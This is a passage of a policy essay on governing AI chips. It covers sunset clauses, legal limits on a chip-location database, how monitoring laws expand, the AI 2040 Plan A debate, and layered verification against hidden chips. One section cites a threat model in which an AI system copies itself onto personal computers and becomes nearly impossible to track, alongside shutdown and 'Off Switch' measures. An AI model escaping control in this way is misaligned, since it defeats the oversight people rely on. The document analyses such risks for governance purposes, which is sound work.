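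*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunset clauses can make matters worse, because legislators accept a harsh law expecting to reconsider it but then fail to do so.

In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (2020), Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues tested both halves of this argument in three experiments with Jewish Israelis. Participants considered whether the security agency should be allowed to use physical measures when interrogating terrorism suspects. They were more willing to approve a temporary policy when it was presented as a compromise. In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, they were also more willing to extend a policy already in force than to approve a new one.

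By contrast, Underhill and Ayres found that a sunset clause did not raise overall support when they showed 1,639 American adults proposed laws on drug overdoses and public health insurance. It did make liberals more willing to accept conservative laws. The proposed laws did not restrict basic rights as interrogation does, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. Both surveyed the public, and legislators may behave differently.

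Sunset clauses seem to work best when the public has learned something damaging about a power and its opponents can block renewal. A compute law could help by requiring the agency to publish its record several months before each renewal vote.

### End dates in compute proposals

Technical designs for compute governance often include expiry dates, but these usually end the owner's permission to use the chips, not the overseer's power over them. Buterin's weekly signatures and most chip licences work this way. Sastry and colleagues propose regular reviews instead of end dates.

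*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty that "shall be of unlimited duration", with a review conference every three years. The conference would assess whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, not whether it was still needed. Every member would have to accept any amendment to the main text, so a single state could block an attempt to narrow the agency's powers.

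The draft does put a time limit on the director-general's emergency changes to thresholds, which need the council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. Leaving would not free it from the treaty's controls, because it might still face sabotage or military action if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms follow from the view behind the treaty that one such system anywhere could kill everyone.

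A treaty's members can also remove its end date. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### Running a location database under legal limits

Other legal limits apply from the day a power begins. Suppose a certified operator checks the location of 100,000 exported chips once a day for a US agency, producing 36.5 million results a year. After five years, a full archive would hold about 180 million results and show how every owner's fleet had grown and moved. If the operator deleted the results of successful checks after 30 days, it would hold about three million at a time.

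| Restraint | Rule for the database | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests | The agency sees failed checks and can ask about a named chip or shipment | It could name thousands of chips |
| Ban on secondary use | Officials may use the data only to enforce export controls | Later laws may add exceptions |
| Deletion date | Successful checks go after 30 days, failed ones when the case closes | Copies may survive elsewhere |
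| Judicial review | The agency needs a court order to see an owner's whole fleet | The court may hear only the government's side |
| Inspector general | An independent official compares every search with a case file | The government may ignore the findings |
| Public reporting | The agency publishes the number of searches, owners affected and errors | Totals can hide a search aimed at one company |

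Suppose a chip in Malaysia misses three checks. The operator sends the agency the chip's serial number and last confirmed region, and the agency contacts the owner. If the owner produces a broken chip, the agency closes the case, and both the agency and the operator delete the record. If the owner can't explain what happened, the agency can ask a judge for the records of the owner's other chips. If a trade official asks for a list of Malaysia's largest AI companies, the official gets nothing because the request is for a different purpose, but the request stays in the log for the inspector general.

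The law should list exactly which records the agency can see. From 2005, section 215 of the US Patriot Act required the government to show only that records were "relevant" to an investigation, and the NSA used it to collect phone records in bulk.

Constitutional law might not fill the gaps. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that the government could get financial records from a third party without a warrant. In 2018 it ruled that obtaining seven days of a phone's location history counts as a search, but it called the decision narrow and did not address national security. A court might well treat the location of a company's chips as an ordinary business record.

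Foreign owners have even less protection. The warrant requirement that reformers want for section 702 would cover only Americans' communications, whereas an export database would mostly list chips held abroad. Foreign owners could challenge a search or correct an error only if the law gave them that right, and they would still depend on American courts to enforce it.

The MIRI draft applies similar limits between states. It allows at most 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites per country each year, though the council could change that number by majority vote. The agency would keep details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. However, a broad exception leaves much of the protection to one person's judgement. The agency could publish detailed information from its tests of AI models if the director-general thought this might be needed to reduce the risk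 of human extinction.

A sunset clause for the database should also cover outstanding orders and the stored data. Otherwise the checks might continue for months after the expiry date, as under section 702, and the agency could keep searching the data after the checks had stopped.

### Waiting out the clock

An end date limits how long an abusive power can last without a vote, but it can also remove protection just before people need it. Suppose each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing, a lapsed power never returns, and a dangerous AI system appears after eight and a half years. The chance that the power is still in force is:

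chance = 0.9^(number of renewals needed)

| Length of each term | Renewals needed | Chance the power is still in force | Longest wait for a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 43% | 1 year |
| 3 years | 2 | 81% | 3 years |
| 5 years | 1 | 90% | 5 years |
| 10 years | 0 | 100% | 10 years |

The 90 percent figure is invented, and legislatures can revive a lapsed power, as Congress did within a day in 2015. But the table shows why very short terms work badly for an insurance policy.

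An opponent who knows the end date can also prepare a data centre and wait. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, the forbidden project would need 1/27 as much compute after three years. The delay could still be worthwhile if others used the time to build defences.

Different renewal rules could ease the problem:

| Rule | What happens if the legislature does nothing | Main drawback |
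|---|---|---|
| Affirmative renewal | The power ends | A scheduling dispute can cause a gap |
| Negative renewal | The power continues | Nobody has to debate it |
| One automatic 90-day extension | The power continues briefly, then ends | It does not resolve a lasting deadlock |
| Wind-down | New orders stop, but old ones run on | Abuse can continue under the old orders |
| Dormancy | Checks and orders stop, but the equipment stays in place | Someone can switch it back on |

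The best basic rule seems to be that each power expires unless it is renewed by a vote, with one short extension allowed to prevent accidental gaps. Powers that could do more harm could have shorter terms. For example, location checks might last five years, while the power to stop chips might last only one and then become dormant. An opponent waiting for the stop power to lapse would still face the location checks.

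A dormant system has to be easy enough to restart that it can help in an emergency, since an opponent might finish a training run before a full vote of the legislature could take place. But if a few officials can restart it in an afternoon, the expiry date gives owners little protection from those officials.

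## Whether a limited, upgradeable system is likely to expand

If officials can cheaply restart or extend equipment in an emergency, they can also extend it cheaply at any other time. Supporters and critics of small early systems agree on this but draw opposite conclusions from it.

Supporters argue that spending a modest amount on a small system now gives governments the ability to do more later, which they need never use if AI proves safe. Harack and colleagues reason this way, writing that "investments in verification today can shape the political possibilities of tomorrow". Critics could read the same sentence as a warning. They think a system that is cheap to extend is likely to be extended, because the government has already paid for most of it and the public has grown used to it.

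Suppose collecting usage reports from exported chips would cost $10 million a year, but only $1 million if location checks were already running. An agency that valued the reports at $3 million would not build a system to collect them, but it would add them to an existing one. In an emergency the reports might be worth $500 million, and the government would pay either price, so already having a system would mainly save time. The lower cost matters most for weakly justified uses. Upgrades should therefore be quick to install but require strict authorisation.

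### From location checks to usage checks

In his 2003 article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh explained how one policy can lead to another. In one of his examples, a city that installs street cameras only for live viewing has already bought much of what it needs to store the footage and recognise faces. Volokh asks whether and how the first step leads to the second, and doesn't claim that it always does.

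A location check might become a usage check, which would report how hard a chip was working or on what. The most obvious reason is that having the first check makes the second cheaper to add. A chip that answers location challenges already has a registered key and firmware that replies to a server, and an agency already investigates chips that don't reply. Nvidia's GPUs also count their own activity, so adding a utilisation figure to each signed reply might take only a firmware update and a few more bytes.

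A limited system could also change attitudes toward expanding it. Volokh argues that people often treat the existence of a law as evidence that it is reasonable, especially on subjects they know little about. Few voters have firm views on chip firmware, so this effect could apply here. After five years of daily location checks, opponents of usage reports would have to explain why chips should not add one number to a message they already send.

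Legal precedent works through courts and through appeals to consistency. If a court let the government demand a chip's location as a condition of export, officials could defend requiring usage reports on the same ground. The Chip Security Act's protective clause would do little to prevent this, because it concerns mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, and reporting usage need not hinder them. Officials would still have to find legal authority for the reports elsewhere.

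Volokh also describes a slippery slope that starts with poor enforcement. Voters who would have accepted having no rule may still dislike seeing people flout it, and so support harsher methods. Location checks miss remote users, and a senator complained about such users before the checks had become law. This is probably the most likely route to usage checks, because it requires only a wish to make the first rule work, not bad motives.

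### What Plan A would require

The AI Futures Project published its Plan A in mid-2026 as part of the scenario *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from about 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander lists its main chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

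- Chip factories, large buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers need permission to resell.
- Data centres meet strict standards of security against hackers.
- Sites that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim.
- Chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Cruder kill switches would do until this is ready.

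In an example from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China. This requirement enforces the agreement, because a government that broke the deal would lose its compute.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would publish the activity of their frontier training sites, while data centres that serve customers would "remain private". The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that optical taps, which copy the light signals in a cable, would still give governments the traffic of these data centres in readable form.

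The monitoring also grows within the scenario. Passages quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040* describe countries confining AI-run industry to special economic zones, with monitoring similar to that of the data centres, and capping growth in the production of robots and compute at fourfold a year. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s. The plan presents these steps as justified by the danger, but the system it describes starts with chips and spreads to factories within a few years.

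Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world today, linked together. Consumer chips would come under control only if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level. Governments might then sell a limited number of production permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both. Alexander stresses that nobody would take away existing devices or need a licence for a new one. He suggests that governments may be able to skip these limits if AI does not cause an economic boom.

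However, Alexander says that production would double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Ordinary sales could therefore trigger the limits even if nobody had shown that consumer devices were dangerous. The largest training run spread across many sites so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. A better condition would also require evidence that large training runs on consumer hardware had become practical.

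Redesigning gaming chips to prevent AI training would be difficult because graphics and AI rely on much the same arithmetic. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that some gaming chips already suit certain compute-intensive workloads and are largely exempt from export controls. A manufacturer could leave out the fast links and large memory that training needs, but this would also make the chips less useful for other work. Programming the chips to detect and block training would put a workload monitor in every home computer that uses one.

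### Alexander and his critics

Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that some of his writing went into the plan. He compares its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and most people never notice the system. He guesses that Plan A would move chips from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries in how strictly they are regulated. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and he considers this a real loss of freedom.

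The comparison with medicines is less reassuring about surveillance than about cost. Alexander writes that pharmacies must also enter each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can read, so the rules cover individual users as well as factories. A record of who used which AI system would be the equivalent under Plan A, but Alexander does not propose one.

Alexander also points out that the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026, including identity checks on customers and on those customers' customers, with hardly any protest. He takes the silence as a sign that people exaggerate the dangers of Plan A. But it also fits another of Volokh's mechanisms, in which people ignore a series of changes because each is too small to fight over.

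*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* concentrates on whether the plan's privacy terms would last. The plan includes zero data retention, under which a company does not store users' questions or the answers. The critique reports these worldwide limits:

| Guarantee | Maximum compute, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| Zero data retention with some probability | 100 million |
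| None | 100 billion |

If all three reached their limits, 99.9 percent of the compute would have no guarantee. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the rate used earlier for a large data centre, the fully private share would give each of 8 billion people about 2,200 tokens a day, or about 1,600 words. That is enough for a few personal questions but not for running a business. According to the critique, only comparatively weak models would qualify.

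The plan has an elaborate mechanism to stop either country from abandoning the limits on AI but, according to the critique, nothing similar to protect privacy. Governments could drop zero data retention and keep the rest of the plan. One reader argued more generally that any plan to spread power has a nearly identical version in which the people who carry it out keep the power, and that they will prefer that version.

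Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI. This is a fair argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that the privacy terms would survive. If the plan works without its more intrusive parts, it should leave them out.

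*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also says that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. Readers answered that using such powers loses the government political support and that companies can fight back in court. Today officials usually have to ask a company for its records and give a reason, whereas a tap could bypass the company. This is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, with political effort falling instead of monetary cost. One of the plan's authors accepted in the discussion that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly.

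The dispute predates Plan A. Some supporters of slowing AI insisted that nobody was proposing a global surveillance state, and cited Shavit's system of hashed records as a way to monitor training privately. A critic replied that Shavit had presented a list of open problems, not a finished system, and that training over the internet would make monitoring more invasive. Most of all, the critic doubted that governments would choose the private version even if it worked. Later engineering has weakened the objection that the system was unfinished, but better engineering cannot settle whether governments would choose it.

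Much of the disagreement is about how soon superintelligence will arrive. Ramez Naam, whom the blogger Zvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" and thinks its central threat is invented. Zvi does not endorse Plan A, but he thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon and that every workable response will have serious drawbacks. He agrees that such a disruptive plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

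Plan A would also be hard to reverse. Chips would build up while the rules held back AI development, creating a stock that Forethought calls "dry tinder". If the stock grew fourfold a year, it would be 64 times as large after three years, and lifting the rules would release all of it at once. Each year the rules worked would therefore give governments another reason to keep them. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, add that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody learned how to make advanced AI safe.

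A comment on Zvi's post, apparently by one of the plan's authors, gives around a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded before 2040. If that happened, the taps and registries could remain in place without the agreement that limited their use.

### How a telephone wiretap law reached the internet

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is an example of an American monitoring requirement that grew. Congress passed it in 1994 because new digital exchanges were making wiretaps harder. It required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order could intercept calls. Supporters presented the law as a way to preserve existing powers, and Congress exempted "information services", which included much of the internet.

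In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required mobile companies to be able to report which antenna a phone was using at the start and end of a call. An appeals court upheld this requirement in 2000. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA, the 1994 act, to internet services. In 2005 the FCC did so for broadband providers and for internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Congress did not have to vote again, because the FCC relied on a clause in the act about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. A divided appeals court upheld the extension in 2006.

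The expansion then slowed. From about 2010 the FBI sought similar requirements for messaging and social media services, but Congress did not pass them. CALEA also left companies free to offer encryption they could not undo themselves. Officials had been able to expand the law where its wording allowed, but failed where they needed new legislation. A chip law that lets an agency choose the "mechanism" would likewise allow some expansion without new legislation.

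In October 2024, news organisations reported that Chinese state-linked hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the hackers had copied some information covered by such orders. They had also stolen call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies. The hackers also had ways in other than the wiretap systems, so the intrusion does not show that CALEA caused all the damage. But American officials went on to advise people to use encrypted messaging, including the kind of service that Congress had declined to bring under CALEA.

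An earlier case in Greece shows the risk of dormant features. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the system for managing wiretaps, but a routine software upgrade had installed the underlying interception functions, which the intruders switched on.

A hacker who takes over a system can use any of its functions, whether or not the law allows the operator to use them. If the system could only locate chips, the hacker would learn roughly where they were. If it could also read workloads or stop chips, the hacker could steal secrets or shut down data centres.

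### Inspectors who kept to their remit

Arms control offers better precedents. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors monitor the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could examine vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile but could not move freely through the factory. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, as the two sides had agreed. American monitoring at Votkinsk continued until 2009 under a separate treaty.

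Nuclear safeguards expanded after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement for wider access. Inspectors gained their new powers through states' consent rather than by reinterpreting the old rules. Each state had to accept the agreement separately, and some, including Brazil, refused for decades.

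The UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s are a warning that a limited monitoring system can be used for other purposes. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence used equipment placed under cover of the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had accepted the inspections after losing a war and could do little to enforce their limits.

In the successful cases, the inspected state could refuse further access and retaliate if the inspectors broke the rules. Companies and ordinary customers have much less power over their own governments. A treaty between rivals may therefore keep inspectors within their remit better than a domestic law, at least on matters where the rivals distrust each other. Such a treaty would do less to protect customers from surveillance that both governments wanted.

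### Physical limits and policy limits

Location checks on today's chips run on firmware that a manufacturer can update. The limits on what they collect are therefore mainly policy limits, which forbid the use of an ability the device has, rather than physical limits, which would make the device unable to collect certain information.

| Device | What keeps it from seeing workloads | How someone could change that | What the design gives up |
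|---|---|---|---|
| Location circuit with no connection to the chip's counters or memory | Its wiring | Replace the chip | Any chance of noticing remote use |
| Building power meter with a filter against fast signals | The filter | Visit the site and swap the meter | Detection of some disguised training |
| Location check in firmware | Its present code | Send a signed update | Assurance that it will remain a location check |
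| Optical tap with a ban on storing messages | A rule | Change or ignore the rule | Privacy if the rule fails |

Physical limits hold even if a legislature, court or hacker wants to remove them. They also reduce what a break-in can expose. But they cannot stop a government from installing a second device beside the first, or from combining location data with electricity bills and customs records. Mainly, they force officials who want to expand the system to do so openly and at some expense.

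Fixed limits make a system slow to adapt. If developers found a way to train models without the rhythm that a filtered meter detects, inspectors would need new meters. Limits built into the chip itself could take years to change, which is too long in an emergency. Firmware can change within days, which helps in a crisis but makes the system easier to expand the rest of the time.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the chip's part of the system simple and fixed, and put anything that might need upgrading in a sealed box outside the chip. Staff could replace the box much sooner than a manufacturer could replace a generation of chips, but they would have to enter the building to do it, so the owner would know.

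Each kind of upgrade should then face an obstacle that matches the power it adds:

| Upgrade | Minimum requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes and more landmark servers | A published agency rule | The overseer learns the same kind of information |
| Reports of utilisation or power use | A new law | The overseer starts to learn how owners use their chips |
| Access to code, data or conversations | A new law and new hardware | Misuse or theft could harm millions of people |
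| Power to stop chips | A new law and new hardware | The overseer gains direct control over owners |
| Coverage of consumer devices | A new law, for future models only | The rules reach ordinary households |
| Sharing data or control with another state | A new treaty | One legislature cannot bind another country |

FlexHEGs with compulsory updates would not fit this scheme, because a single update could move them down several rows.

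These requirements would slow a government that had a good reason to act. Buterin suggests agreeing in advance on triggers, such as a devastating pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent, that would make both sides more open to a slowdown. People who think AI will stay manageable could accept this because they expect the triggers never to occur. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already crossed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

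A trigger would be easier to honour if it only forced a prompt vote on a specific upgrade. The government could have the devices built and tested beforehand and store them, so that installation could start soon after the vote. Some would become obsolete without being used, but nobody could switch them on remotely while they were in storage.

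## How much protection the restrained designs keep

If a government keeps its strongest equipment in storage until a vote approves its use, it has to learn of a danger early enough to install the equipment. In an emergency, it would want a warning, proof that other developers are still complying, and a way to stop the dangerous run. Most of the restrained designs offer only one or two of these.

### What each design could do in an emergency

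| Design | Warning | Proof of compliance | Stopping a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | If chips move or go silent | Only of where the chips are | No |
| Power meter | If it recognises training | No | No |
| Attestation | If a report is missing or wrong | For the software it covers | No |
| Hashed records with reruns | At the next spot check | For declared work | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | If a proof is missing | For a committed run | No |
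| Expiring licence | No | No | When the licence runs out |
| FlexHEG with compulsory updates | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the enclosure holds |

A location check alone cannot stop a training run. Suppose a company in Singapore uses 17,000 B200s for 100 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a landmark server checks every chip once a day. The server receives 1.7 million correct replies and the run finishes on schedule. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats location as a first step, because authorities have to know where chips are before they can go there to inspect them or shut them down.

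Shutting down a known data centre is technically simple. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to every chip from a single point, and treats this as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. A domestic court could order a shutdown within days, but a shutdown abroad depends on the host government, which may be running the project.

That delay matters less for a training run, which can last months, than for a finished model that is already attacking computer networks. Barnett and colleagues also consider an AI system that has copied itself onto personal computers. They think tracking it down could be effectively impossible. The remedies they list for further study include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. No design in the table would help, because they all apply to AI chips.

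States cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing or run a joint system to detect and respond to computing emergencies. Harack and colleagues think states could verify compliance after five years of serious effort, but answer only "maybe" for the joint system.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls on governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects worldwide. Even without remote control of the chips, a restrained system could provide much of this, including a list of addresses, trained inspectors and a legal procedure for ordering a shutdown.

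### Declared work and hidden chips

An inspectorate can be excellent at checking the data centres it knows about and still miss a violation somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two problems. The verifier has to check that declared computing follows the rules, and that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared. Each problem has two parts:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
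- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do any other work?
- Are there data centres or large collections of chips that nobody declared?

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If the first three would each catch a violation 95 percent of the time and the search for hidden chips 30 percent of the time, the whole system has about a 30 percent chance of catching a careful cheater. (A cheater might also divide the work, with a little at a declared site and a little at a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check than for the total.)

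They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

1. Security features inside the AI chips.
2. Taps on the network cables.
3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence agencies.

The layers support one another because defeating a technical layer takes people, any of whom could reveal the effort. For example, a government that wanted to sabotage the security features in its chips might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to alter the hardware and managers to approve the change.

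The restrained designs lose more protection against hidden chips than against any other threat. In the first layer, Baker and colleagues deal with hidden chips by having chips refuse to run forbidden work. For the two layers of external devices, they suggest using sealed servers that refuse forbidden work and keeping track of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. A system that rejects remote or automatic shutdown gives up both the chips and the servers that refuse work, which leaves tracking as its only technical way to deal with hidden chips.

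Suppose each layer has a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If the layers are independent, the formula for random chip returns gives a 95 percent chance that at least one of the six exposes the cluster, and an 87 percent chance for the four that remain without the locks. But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work depend on the loyalty of the same few people. If those three layers succeed or fail together, they count as one, and the chance falls to 87 percent for the full system and 64 percent for the restrained one.

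### Chips that have already disappeared

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips can escape official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

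The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. They assumed investigators had discovered between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but the detection rate is largely a guess based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

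The estimate shows that export records and customs checks can miss far more chips than a forbidden project would need. For example, 10,000 H100s, or 1.5 percent of the median estimate, could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 39 days. The smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, however, because the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them under a treaty. They are also spread among many buyers.

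Satellites would have trouble finding anything smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. The table combines the paper's description of what is visible from outside with the 30 percent utilisation assumed throughout.

| H100s at the site | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
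|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 4 days | 39 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 39 days | 13 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 13 months | 11 years |

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, the survey can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Electricity records are little help in finding something as small as the container, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. Searching the records would mean examining the consumption of many innocent customers.

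Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The smuggling estimate suggests that tracking would be imperfect, though it covers a period when few chips had any location check.

### What records and people can add

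Trade and company records can reveal hidden chips without anyone inspecting a workload. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. In Southeast Asian trade data, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Both findings are far smaller than the $2.5 billion of diverted servers alleged in the Super Micro case, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the problem. The records are more useful for identifying buyers, routes and intermediaries than for measuring the total amount of diversion.

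Comparing two sets of records can also expose a discrepancy. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The discrepancy gives investigators a reason to ask where the other 50,000 are, though it doesn't prove that they went to China. A location check on each chip would help to answer that question.

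Whistleblowers may know things that appear in no record. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 94 percent. A government that picked loyal staff and watched them closely might reduce each person's chance to 0.1 percent, which would lower the chance of at least one report to 25 percent. With only 30 people, it would be 26 percent even if each person's chance were still 1 percent. This protection therefore weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering and projects need fewer people.

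Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately see what their employer has declared and meet the verifiers regularly in person, which would make the employees harder to silence. Questions would stay within an agreed scope. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing people outside the laboratories, such as hardware sellers and air-conditioning installers, and having police pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips.

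These methods can avoid exposing companies' data while still invading the privacy of individuals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists polygraph tests, international search warrants and software that monitors employees under inspectors' supervision. Barnett and colleagues include tracking where key researchers are and who employs them, and rate this as ready to use. Baker and colleagues discuss better lie detection but decline to recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

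Intelligence agencies don't need consent from the country they are watching, so they can find violations that a cooperative system would miss. But third countries can't easily check their claims, and the people they spy on have little protection. A system that reveals almost nothing about chips may leave governments more dependent on spying, so a fair account of its privacy has to include the people-based methods that fill its gaps.

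### Retrofits, new chips and waiting times

The feasibility reviews of 2025 and 2026 broadly agree on which methods could come first. The table also draws on Scher and Thiergart's estimate for a retrofitted FlexHEG.

| Approach | When it could be ready | Existing chips it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Now, if governments agree | Any at sites that inspectors know or staff report |
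| Cloud companies' records | Now | Rented chips |
| Location checks in firmware | Near term | Recent models whose owners install the update |
| External taps and sensors, with a shared checking facility | By about the end of 2031, with serious effort | Most of those in declared data centres |
| Retrofitted FlexHEG | Under two years to design and test, plus installation | Those in declared data centres that engineers can refit |
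| Hardware built into new chips | 5.5 to 8 years | None |

The reviews disagree less about location checks than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled location tracking their lowest grade for readiness in July 2025. Ansari called location checks "near-term" in April 2026, but was rating software on existing chips, and wrote that hardware with strong protection against tampering still needs research. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has since supported the more optimistic view of the software.

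Retrofitting avoids the cost of replacing existing chips, which Baker and colleagues calculate at $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts would cost about $600 billion. External devices would be cheaper, but precise measurement might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total. Using one per server rack would require far fewer sensors but leave more room for hidden work.

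Governments could instead wait for new chips to outnumber old ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If it kept growing at that rate and every new chip carried the mechanism, older chips would make up 10 percent of the total after two years and 1 percent after four. The mechanism would soon cover most of the computing power available to the leading developers. But many of the old chips would still work, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the old chips' combined computing power already equalled that of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Their shrinking share would do little to reduce the risk from a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level.

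Some of the methods that are ready soonest are intrusive. Scher and Thiergart say that more access can often substitute for missing technology, which in practice means having inspectors on site to count chips and install cameras. A government that needs proof next year would probably have to accept these inspections, because the technology that would let it reveal less takes longer to build.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival states could verify it by monitoring a few dozen factories with satellite images and electricity data, without inspecting any customer's workload. This would protect privacy very well, but it would deprive everyone of new chips, including hospitals and universities, and would not affect existing ones.

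### If dangerous AI arrives in 2027, or in 2040

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier, and its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, moved them much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

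If they are right, a programme that started in January 2027 to build enforcement into new chips would still be at the design stage. AI could speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and owners would have to buy them. Only the first three approaches in the table could do much by the end of 2027, and none of them can stop a chip remotely.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. If the deadline is 2040, even the slowest design in the table would be in wide use five years early.

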